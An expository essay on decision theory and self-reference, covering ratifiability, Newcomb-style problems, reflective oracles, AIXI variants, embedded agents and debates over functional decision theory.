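Going to Homs is the only ratifiable choice, and indecision between Aleppo and Damascus is unstable. A traveler who chooses Homs can give the same defense as people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem: the gas is already in place, and he can only make the best of it. But he gets −20, when going to Aleppo would almost certainly have given him −1.

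Schwarz doesn't know what to recommend. One possibility is to treat "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single option, which passes the test when compared with Homs. In cases with no stable solution, he considers saying that every act is irrational, or that decision theory has no advice.

Gallow prefers to measure how well each option does against the others once the agent has chosen it. A traveler who chooses Homs thinks it is 5 better than the other cities. One who chooses Aleppo thinks it is 9 better than Homs, so Gallow would go to Aleppo or Damascus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a theory of degrees of ratifiability, which Gallow and David Barnett developed separately. Jack Spencer objects that the theory sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that looks better than all the others once the agent knows she will take it.

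### Knowing one's own reasons

Ellery Eells tried to reconcile evidential decision theory (EDT) with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem without adding any requirement. If the agent feels a tickle in its finger exactly when the opaque box is full, then once it has checked for the tickle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both.

Real agents don't get such tickles, but Eells argued that their own beliefs and desires can give them the same evidence. In his view, whatever enabled the predictor to foresee a rational agent's choice must affect the choice through those beliefs and desires, so an agent that knows them already has all the evidence its choice could provide. Critics replied that many agents don't know their own minds so well, and that decision theory should apply to them too. Sobel adds that self-knowledge wouldn't help the man in the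 cinema. His first EDT calculation favors going, and each recalculation makes him more confident that he will go and that there is popcorn.

Skyrms found a different problem by modeling Eells's agent as it deliberates. For the Newcomb objective, let d be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. Under EDT, the value of taking one box exceeds the value of taking both by 10d − 5, so taking one box is better only when d is above 1/2.

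Skyrms assumed that d falls toward zero as the agent becomes certain of its choice. Suppose d = 3.2x(1 − x), where x is the probability of taking both boxes. An agent that starts at x = 1/2 has d = 0.8, so it moves toward taking one box. It stops at about x = 0.19, leaning toward one box but still undecided, because d has fallen to 1/2 and the two acts are equally good. Only an agent that starts with x above about 0.81 ends up taking both.

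In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) questions why a rational agent would stop there. The acts may be equally good for now, but they still carry evidence about the box, so the agent can learn more by thinking. In Huttegger's model, d keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. Suppose d starts at 0.8 and halves every round, and x changes by 0.05 for each unit of difference in value. Then x falls from 0.5 to 0.35 before rising through 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75 to 1, so the agent takes both boxes.

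This works only if the agent believes that only its beliefs, desires and decision rule will determine its choice. If the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent can't discover by reflection, d may never fall far enough.

The agreement doesn't extend to every problem either. Skyrms proves that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make EDT and CDT agree in all cases. His example is the Nice Demon, which has the payoffs of the conforming objective. Under EDT, an agent certain that the demon has predicted correctly values A at 2 and B at 1, however long it deliberates. If it becomes certain that it will take B, it still prefers A under EDT, but under CDT it prefers B, by 1 to 0.

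### The debate in recent years

Recent work has focused on unstable problems with a safe option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man in Damascus gets 100 if he avoids Death and nothing if he doesn't, but can also go to a third city for a sure 40. If Death predicts that he will go there, Death picks one of the other two cities at random. The man's estimates for Aleppo and Damascus always add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more, and CDT never recommends the third city. But a man who goes to Aleppo or Damascus almost always gets nothing.

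In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Ian Wells regard choosing the safe option in such cases as rational. They also reject the principle behind the usual argument for taking both boxes, which tells an agent to avoid an act if another would be better whatever the facts it can't influence turn out to be. Their own argument for taking both is based on how rational choice relates to the value an act would actually produce.

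Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the gamble only to agents indifferent to risk. A cautious agent may prefer a sure 40 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. Supporters of CDT can accept such caution, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and that the appeal of the safe option is misleading.

Removing instability altogether also has drawbacks. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible stable theory can satisfy the principle that an agent should prefer A to B if it would prefer A whether or not some event occurred. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to instability are hard to combine with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists cases with no ratifiable option, or several, as an open problem.

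### The three objectives

If an agent can't randomize, the main proposals give these answers for the three small objectives:

| Rule | Contrarian | Conforming | Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a ratifiable option | none available | A or B | both boxes |
| Weirich's two steps | A or B | A | both boxes |
| Highest degree of ratifiability | A or B | A | both boxes |
| EDT | A or B | A | one box |

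If the agent can randomize, its ratifiable policies under each objective are the same as its consistent self-predictions. All three solutions of the conforming objective are therefore ratifiable, including the mixture worth 2/3. The two rules that also rank the options choose A, which is worth 2.

For the Newcomb objective, that further ranking makes no difference, because only the policy worth 5 is ratifiable. Supporters of CDT blame the low payoff on a predictor that rewards irrationality. That defense is less useful to a programmer who chooses the agent's policy before the predictor examines it, because the policy worth 10 is still available then. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares propose handling unstable problems with functional decision theory, which also recommends taking one box.

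## How can a machine answer questions about its own output?

Newcomb's problem assumes a predictor that is usually right about the agent. Such a predictor may be impossible if the agent is a program that can consult it before acting. An agent with a self-prediction term in its objective is in this position whenever it looks up a forecast of the action it is currently choosing.

### The contrary program

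Suppose a programmer tries to write Predict, which takes the code of any program and always reports, after a finite time, either 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. Someone else then writes a program called Contrary, which does three things:

1. It gets a copy of its own code.
2. It runs Predict on that code.
3. It outputs the opposite of the forecast.

If the forecast is 1, Contrary outputs 0, and if the forecast is 0, Contrary outputs 1. Predict is therefore wrong about Contrary or never finishes, so nobody can write a Predict that always works. The first step is possible because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programmers can give any program access to its own code. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonalization, after a proof in which Georg Cantor changed every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table.

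The obvious way to forecast a program's output is to run it. This works if the program eventually stops and doesn't consult the forecast. But if Predict worked this way, Contrary would run Predict, which would run a second Contrary, which would run Predict again, and so on without end.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same difficulty in Matching Pennies, where the two players are programs that know each other's code. If the first player is certain to play heads and the second can predict this, the second plays tails. But if the first can predict that, it plays tails to match. The economist Ken Binmore concluded that a machine can't both play the game and predict its opponents perfectly.

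Extra computing power doesn't help. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, which is enough to predict what the program will do. But if Contrary can use the oracle too, it is no longer an ordinary program, so the oracle doesn't work on it.

Forecasting probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. If Predict could calculate the exact probability that a program outputs 1, Contrary could output 1 when the forecast for itself is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No forecast would then be correct, for the same reason that no probability fits the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2."

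### An oracle that may answer at random

A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by giving up a little information. Like the halting oracle, it is hypothetical, but it answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. These programs can also toss coins. Each question names a program and a threshold t, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than t. For programs that are sure to stop, Fallenstein and colleagues define the answers as follows:

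- If the probability is above t, the answer is certain to be yes.
- If the probability is below t, the answer is certain to be no.
- If the probability is exactly t, the answer can be yes or no, and the oracle may choose at random.

For each question, the oracle answers yes with a fixed probability, and each answer is independent, even when a program repeats the question.

Contrary can now query the oracle on whether Contrary's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability y, Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − y.

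- If y is below 1/2, Contrary outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always say yes, so y should be 1.
- If y is above 1/2, Contrary outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always say no, so y should be 0.
- If y is 1/2, Contrary's probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may say yes half the time.

Only the last case is consistent. If Contrary's question used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7.

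A program can still use the oracle to estimate a probability. It compares the probability with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. Ten queries narrow the probability to within about 0.001. If a threshold equals the probability exactly, the oracle's answer may be random, but the estimate is still sound because either answer leaves the right value at the edge of the remaining interval. However, a program can't use this search to find out which side of 1/2 its own probability lies on and then do the opposite, because the oracle gives either answer to that question with equal probability.

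### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof imagines an infinite table. For every question, the table gives the chance of a yes. For every program at every stage of its calculation, it gives the probability that the program will output 1. The entries have to satisfy two rules:

1. The entry for a question follows from comparing the program's entry with the threshold, as in the definition above.
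2. The entry for a program follows from its next step. If the program is about to toss a fair coin, its entry is the average of the entries for the two stages that could come next. If it is about to ask the oracle a question, the average is weighted by the chance of a yes. If it has stopped, its entry is its output.

Applying the rules to any table gives a set of revised tables, and a table that belongs to its own set describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem gives conditions under which such a table exists, and Fallenstein and colleagues use a version that covers infinite lists. The revised tables form a convex set because the oracle may answer yes with any probability at a tie. The map from tables to sets of revised tables has a closed graph because if a sequence of program entries approaches a number above the threshold, the entries eventually all exceed the threshold, and the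 required answer is yes from then on.

The second rule barely constrains programs that never stop. If a program is stuck in a loop, its entry only has to equal the entry for the next stage of the loop, so any number satisfies the rule. For example, the oracle may answer as if the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, even though the program never outputs anything.

### Choosing between two actions

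An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose it has a model of the world that returns the utility of either action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model can be random, and it can contain other agents. The agent can't simply run the model many times and take the average, because another agent in the model might be doing the same, and neither would finish. Instead, it writes a test program that outputs 1 with probability

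(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities that the model returns for actions 1 and 0. It then asks the oracle whether the test program outputs 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. This is true exactly when action 1 is better on average, so the agent takes action 1 after a yes and action 0 after a no.

For example, let action 0 pay $20 and action 1 pay $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The test program outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle returns no and the agent takes the $20. The agent always finishes because it makes a single query and never runs the test program. With more than two actions, it compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

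This agent doesn't face the five-and-ten problem, because it gets the value of each action from its model rather than from proofs about what it will do. The model has to describe what each action would cause, so the agent follows causal decision theory (CDT).

When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each with a model that contains the other, the only solution is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2, as in the ordinary game. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers instead of coin tosses. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents in any such game play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly.

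Ordinary game theory lists a game's players separately, but here a player is just another program in the environment. Because each of the oracle's answers is a separate random event, another program can learn that a player is equally likely to choose each option, but it can't predict the player's next move. Death therefore can do no better than chance against a man who consults the oracle about where to go.

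### One objective, three oracles

The three small objectives fit this framework if the agent's model of the world runs a second copy of the agent and the agent's reward depends on what the copy does. Under the contrarian objective, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it and the copy choose different actions. If the copy chooses A with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p for A and p for B. With any reflective oracle, the agent chooses A with probability 1/2.

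Under the conforming objective, the agent gets a reward of 2 for taking A if the copy takes A, and 1 for taking B if the copy takes B. Halving these rewards fits them to the scale from 0 to 1. If A is action 1, the test program outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 3p/4, where p is the probability that the copy takes A. Since the agent takes A when the oracle answers yes, p is also the probability that the oracle answers yes.

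| Chance of a yes (p) | Test program outputs 1 with probability | Required answer | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | no | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | either | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/8 | yes | not consistent |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 2 |

Three kinds of reflective oracle therefore exist for this objective, one for each solution. Fallenstein and colleagues prove the corresponding result for games, that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. The definition of a reflective oracle does not favor the best solution. An agent with the first kind of oracle always takes B and gets 1, even though all of the oracle's answers are correct.

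For the Newcomb objective, the copy replaces the predictor. With every reflective oracle, the agent takes both boxes and gets 5. The oracle guarantees an accurate prediction, but the agent still compares its actions as CDT does.

### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a search that gets closer and closer to one:

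1. List all possible questions in a fixed order.
2. At stage k, guess the chance of a yes for each of the first k questions, in steps of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps each, using the guesses as the oracle's answers, and check for contradictions.
4. If there are none, refine the guesses and add the next question. If every refinement leads to a contradiction, go back and change an earlier guess.

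For Contrary's question about itself, guesses of 0 and 1 both fail once the program has run for enough steps to produce an output, but a guess of 1/2 does not. Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, and the existence proof shows that some sequence of guesses never fails. The search therefore returns to each stage only finitely many times, and its guesses converge to the answers of a reflective oracle.

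Quantities that a program can approach in this way are called limit computable. The definition doesn't specify how long the program takes, and no program can compute that time for a reflective oracle. If one could, Contrary could calculate the oracle's chance of a yes to within 1/3 without consulting the oracle. It could then calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite. Since this version of Contrary uses no randomness, the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

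Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Otherwise, a program could use it to calculate the limits of the search, and Contrary could again do the opposite of a definite answer.

### The grain of truth

The agents described so far know the world they are in, including each other's programs. A Bayesian agent may instead start with hypotheses about the others, assign each hypothesis a probability, and revise those probabilities as it observes the others' actions. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such agents come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game they understand, if each initially assigns a positive probability to the policies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

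The condition is hard to meet because it, too, is circular. The first agent's best policy depends on its hypotheses about the second agent, and the second agent's hypotheses must include that policy. Adding it to them can change the second agent's best policy, and the first agent's hypotheses may not include the new one.

Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player expects the other to follow a policy from a certain set: cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. The best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect for good. This policy is also in the set. But if the set also includes the policy of copying the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best reply.

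Their general solution is the list of all programs that can consult a given reflective oracle, including every ordinary program. An agent that weighs all these programs as hypotheses and picks the best action is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list too. A 2025 paper by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor develops this solution further.

A grain of truth isn't enough for agents to reach an equilibrium if they don't know what game they are playing. In another example, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first, which wins when the pennies match, repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads and wins only a third of the time, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of the sequence. Each agent believes that leaving its routine would probably bring a reward of 0 forever, so it never tries and never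 learns that this is false. Leike and colleagues show that agents approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

These results extend a theory of ideal agents that Hutter began in 2000 with AIXI. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI isn't part of any environment it considers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game's world from outside.

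Giving AIXI's hypotheses an ordinary oracle doesn't let AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the best predictor for all programs with a given oracle needs a stronger oracle than those programs have. Giving the programs the stronger oracle makes new hypotheses possible, and the best predictor for those needs an even stronger one. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the programs it makes predictions about, so an AIXI that uses this predictor can consider such worlds.

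Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict its own policy as well as its environment. It chooses the action with the highest Q-value, assuming that it will then behave as it predicts, so it doesn't have to plan far ahead. At first its predictions may describe a poor policy, and it improves on that policy by one step. As it learns to predict its improved behavior, the next improvement starts from a better policy, so its choices can reflect longer and longer plans.

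Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act optimally under a further condition, roughly that its predicted policy isn't much worse in situations it avoids than in those it reaches. They conjectured that this condition holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues disproved this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). They showed that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail forever in some environments, even when its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, if it shares AIXI's preference for short programs and program length is measured in certain ways.

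The delivery robot can fail this way if it wrongly predicts that it would take the empty branch at the second fork. Turning right then seems worth 0, so it turns left for the reward of 3 and never finds out what it would have done there. Planning one step further would fix this, but the same problem could recur on a longer road. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan further and further ahead over time come to act optimally according to their own beliefs.

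### Agents inside their own models

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have a single set of hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. When such an agent considers an action, it first estimates which universes it would probably be in if it took that action.

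This makes a difference in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe hold the copy's choice fixed and defect. An embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. It reasons as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, and would take one box in the Newcomb objective if it believed its choice was good evidence about the prediction. A reflective oracle can support either kind of agent, so solving the problem of self-reference doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and EDT.

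Meulemans and colleagues also propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative to reflective oracles. It is a predictor that averages over all programs of a certain kind, which can query an oracle about the predictor's own forecasts. Unlike a reflective oracle, it gives no weight to outputs that a program never produces. However, every agent that uses it must start with the same probabilities and can make only a limited number of queries before each output, which rules out planning over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but they don't know whether it is unique.

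### Predicting a sequence that reacts to the forecast

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which also averages over programs and favors short ones. This method can miss a very simple pattern. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the other bits can be anything. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that someone who knows the predictor's forecasts can choose the free bits so that the predictor never becomes reliably confident about the repeated ones. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations together. If the free bits are its actions and each observation repeats the last action, some sequences of actions would keep the agent from learning this rule. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

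Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle always learns the pattern. The proof uses a hypothesis that predicts repetition for every second bit and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. With a reflective oracle, the predictor considers this hypothesis, so it can't do much worse than the hypothesis in the long run. If the rule and some fixed overhead took 100 bits to describe, fewer than 3,500 of the predictor's forecasts for the repeated bits would be off by more than 0.1, however long the sequence. The rule can also be probabilistic, such as one where every second bit is 1 with probability 0.7.

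The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it makes forecasts near 0.7 often enough, about 70% of those bits turn out to be 1. In a contrarian sequence, the next bit is 1 if the predictor gave 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast above 0.6 is then followed by a 0, so a calibrated predictor can make only finitely many such forecasts. The same is true of forecasts below 0.4, and of any other limits on either side of 1/2. The forecasts therefore approach 1/2, the solution of the contrarian objective.

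### What a real agent would lack

Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is an excellent and perhaps underrated model of an agent that is part of its world. Its one serious limitation, in their view, is that it assumes unlimited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from running faster, so it is unclear how the model applies to an agent that could improve itself.

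A real agent would have to stop the search for an oracle early and act on its current guesses. These could still change, and no general rule could determine how much longer the agent should wait. The definition of a reflective oracle also assumes that every program consults the same one, but two agents that searched separately might converge to different oracles if they listed the questions in different orders. In a game where both do best by matching, one agent's oracle might then always lead it to take A while the other's always led it to take B. Each agent would have a consistent prediction of both players but be wrong about the other.

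## Does functional decision theory remove the circle?

A reflective oracle can make an agent's prediction of itself accurate, but an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) still holds that prediction fixed while comparing actions. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes letting the prediction change with the action. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function. It picks the output that would give the best overall result, counting the output's effects everywhere that anyone computes or predicts the function.

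### Two calculators

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one answer can infer the other because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. The term also covers ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator shows and would have written something else if it had shown something else. It doesn't cover coincidence, such as two calculators both happening to be pink, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

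The same relation can hold between choices. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, defecting is worth more whatever the twin does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Under FDT, the agent assumes that her twin will make the same choice she does, so she compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, and cooperates.

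Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating, because it would be good news. But EDT and FDT can disagree when a decision is evidence of something it doesn't affect. Suppose a homeowner has heard a rumor that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because her decision affects when the letter comes but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is, say, 1%, a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10,000.

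### A formula that contains itself

A CDT agent that has observed x chooses the action a that maximizes

E(V | do(act = a), x),

where V is its utility and "do" marks an outside intervention. The formula for FDT is

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P represents the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of dependencies, including those on the outputs of mathematical functions. The intervention sets FDT(P, G, x), which is the output of the same function that the formula defines.

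Yudkowsky and Soares consider this self-reference harmless. The agent's model of the world needs a variable that stands for the function's output, but the agent doesn't have to know that output in advance. It sets the variable to each action in turn, works out the resulting utility, and returns the action with the highest utility. The model also has to contain a description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that the program Contrary can get a copy of its own code.

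FDT's main gap is that it doesn't explain how the agent gets the graph G. Ideally, the agent would suppose that "FDT(P, G, x) = a" is true and work out what follows, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define that operation, so they assume instead that the agent already has G. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer a graph of causes from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for the other kinds of dependence in G. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

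### Comparing whole worlds

If Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent values taking only the opaque box at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $11,000. It takes one box and is nearly sure that the box is full. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because being nearly sure of this seems to give the agent a reason to take both. The agent still prefers one box because when it imagines its function returning "both," it also imagines the predictor having foreseen that, so the opaque box is probably empty. Becoming certain of its choice doesn't change the comparison, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT doesn't need a test of ratifiability.

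An FDT agent also does not need to search for a prediction that would lead it to act as predicted. It evaluates each option together with the prediction that it will take that option, then chooses the option that scores highest.

Expecting to make a bad choice can't lead an FDT agent to make it either. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check. If an EDT agent expects to take the $1, then taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck, so it takes the $1, as it expected. An FDT agent takes the $100, because its decision function doesn't affect whether a ray strikes.

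### The three objectives

For the three small objectives, FDT recommends the policy that earns the most when the prediction is correct.

- **Conforming:** The agent takes A and gets 2. An agent that has always expected to take B, and would get 1 for it, can still reason that a different output would have come with a different expectation.
- **Newcomb:** The agent takes one box and gets 10.
- **Contrarian:** If the predictor foresees the act itself, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. It can earn 1/2 only by tossing a fair coin that the predictor can't foresee.

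FDT can also help when no consistent prediction exists. In an earlier example, action A gives a reward of 1 if the predicted probability of A is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 1/2. An agent that takes A with probability 0.49 gets an expected reward of 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745. No policy is best, because a probability closer to 1/2 but still below it always gives a higher expected reward, but the agent can get as close to 0.75 as it likes.

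The contrarian objective makes it hard to compare decision theories fairly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They think the fair comparison would be with a CDT agent facing a copy of itself, but they have no general rule for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into its equivalent for another.

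### Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that survival is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect. On one leading version of CDT, the man stops deliberating when he assigns probability 0.5005 to staying. He dies in either city, and nearly half the time he also wastes a dollar. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and keeps the dollar.

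Now suppose that fleeing is free and someone offers to sell the man a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict, for $1. An FDT agent buys it, since the coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499 and going to either city without it is worth nothing. But a CDT agent never buys it, because one of the two cities, Aleppo or Damascus, always seems worth at least $500. It never chose the safe third city for the same reason.

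In a third version, the man can also climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds him there, the climb is worth $500 overall, because he talks with the gods. If Death goes elsewhere, the climb costs him $1 more than his survival is worth. If the man holds Death's location fixed, both cities look better than the mountain wherever Death is, so standard versions of CDT reject the climb. A CDT agent therefore dies in a city with nothing, while an FDT agent climbs the mountain and dies with $500.

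Not everyone sees these results as evidence against CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 post based on a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz says that most supporters of CDT wouldn't agree that it goes wrong in the coin case.

### If arithmetic were different

A function can't have any output except the one it has. To ask what would happen if FDT recommended something else is therefore like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and in this setting they are also known as logical counterfactuals. Schwarz knows of no good model for them and has three specific worries:

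1. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. "If FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty" would then be true, but so would "If FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be full."
2. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining sure of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities.
3. It is unclear what else should change. If FDT had a different output in one problem, it might also have a different output in others. An agent could then choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

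Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A. This supposition could be true, so it would avoid the impossibility.

MacAskill (2019) adds in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the laws of physics depend on mathematics, so the closest world in which a sum has a different answer might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that may be impossible. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of this skill, such as judging how a predictor would respond to a different choice. This answer is reasonable for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will choose, but weaker for one that can prove what it will choose, as the five-and-ten problem shows.

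The researcher Abram Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious but doubts that other theories avoid it. A program that follows EDT also needs a way to handle cases where it can prove which action it will take. Demski suggests that logical dependence may even be easier to learn than causal dependence. For example, a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma many times against an exact simulation of itself sees the simulation match every move, so it may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two run on separate computers. Demski concedes that a robot might reach this conclusion by accident rather than by a principled method.

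### Which systems compute the same function?

MacAskill's next objection uses the example of a calculator from a foreign country that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and none where an ordinary one shows a minus sign. The two calculators compute the same function if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different functions if the sign has its usual meaning. MacAskill argues that there is no further fact about which is true. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has computed the agent's decision function, and FDT gives no definite advice.

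What an FDT agent does can depend on how someone draws the graph, as a case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She wants them gone but strongly prefers not to die, and she believes that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath is a matter of how a person would act, then it depends on her decision function, and an FDT agent never presses the button. The paper also describes a graph for cases in which a condition like psychopathy partly controls the agent's actions but doesn't depend on her decision function. In one such case, with different payoffs, an FDT agent takes the risky action.

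Many predictors don't compute anything like the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagines one that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does, even though the appeal of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. He also imagines making a crude predictor gradually more sophisticated. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

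*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 post, replaces the question of whether two processes are the same with one an agent can investigate. The agent starts with the action CDT recommends, then looks for a way to translate its own inputs and outputs into those of some process in the world. For the foreign calculator, the translation adds or removes the minus sign. The agent can test a proposed translation by comparing code, looking for inputs on which the two processes disagree, or checking a predictor's record in randomized trials. It weights the translation by the probability that it is correct, and departs from CDT only if it expects a better outcome from doing so.

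In the Newcomb objective, let q be the probability that the prediction really follows the agent's choice. If it doesn't, suppose the opaque box is full with probability r. Then

one box is worth 10q + 10r(1 − q), and both are worth 5 + 10r(1 − q).

Taking one box is better when q is above 1/2. The advice still switches at a single point, but the two options are worth nearly the same near that point, so a tiny change in the predictor barely changes the agent's expected payoff.

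The post applies this method to several predictors. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor knows only its nationality, and usually does the same if the predictor is a person with good intuition. It takes one box if the predictor simulates it accurately. An agent that can tell whether it is in a simulation takes one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, which earns 15 in the Newcomb objective.

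In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) reaches similar verdicts using CDT alone. Neal recommends taking both boxes when facing realistic predictors, which would rely on statistical patterns. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. On the view that a mind consists in what a system does, the simulation would be conscious. Participants then couldn't tell whether they were the simulation or the real person, so CDT would recommend taking one box.

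In the Newcomb objective, for example, the agent may think it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box then adds 10 if it is the simulation, because the predictor fills the box, and loses 5 if it is the real agent, because it gives up the transparent box. This assumes that the simulated agent cares what the real one gets. Neal also finds that choosing at random may be best if the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several.

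### Taking a known loss

Critics object most strongly to cases in which an FDT agent knowingly accepts a loss. In MacAskill's best-known example, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right one costs $100. The left one is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the person to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the person, forecast that they would take the right box, and so put the bomb in the left one. She would have put no bomb there if she had forecast that they would take the left box. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining all this. FDT recommends taking the left box despite the bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, an agent that is certain of all the payoffs should take the highest one.

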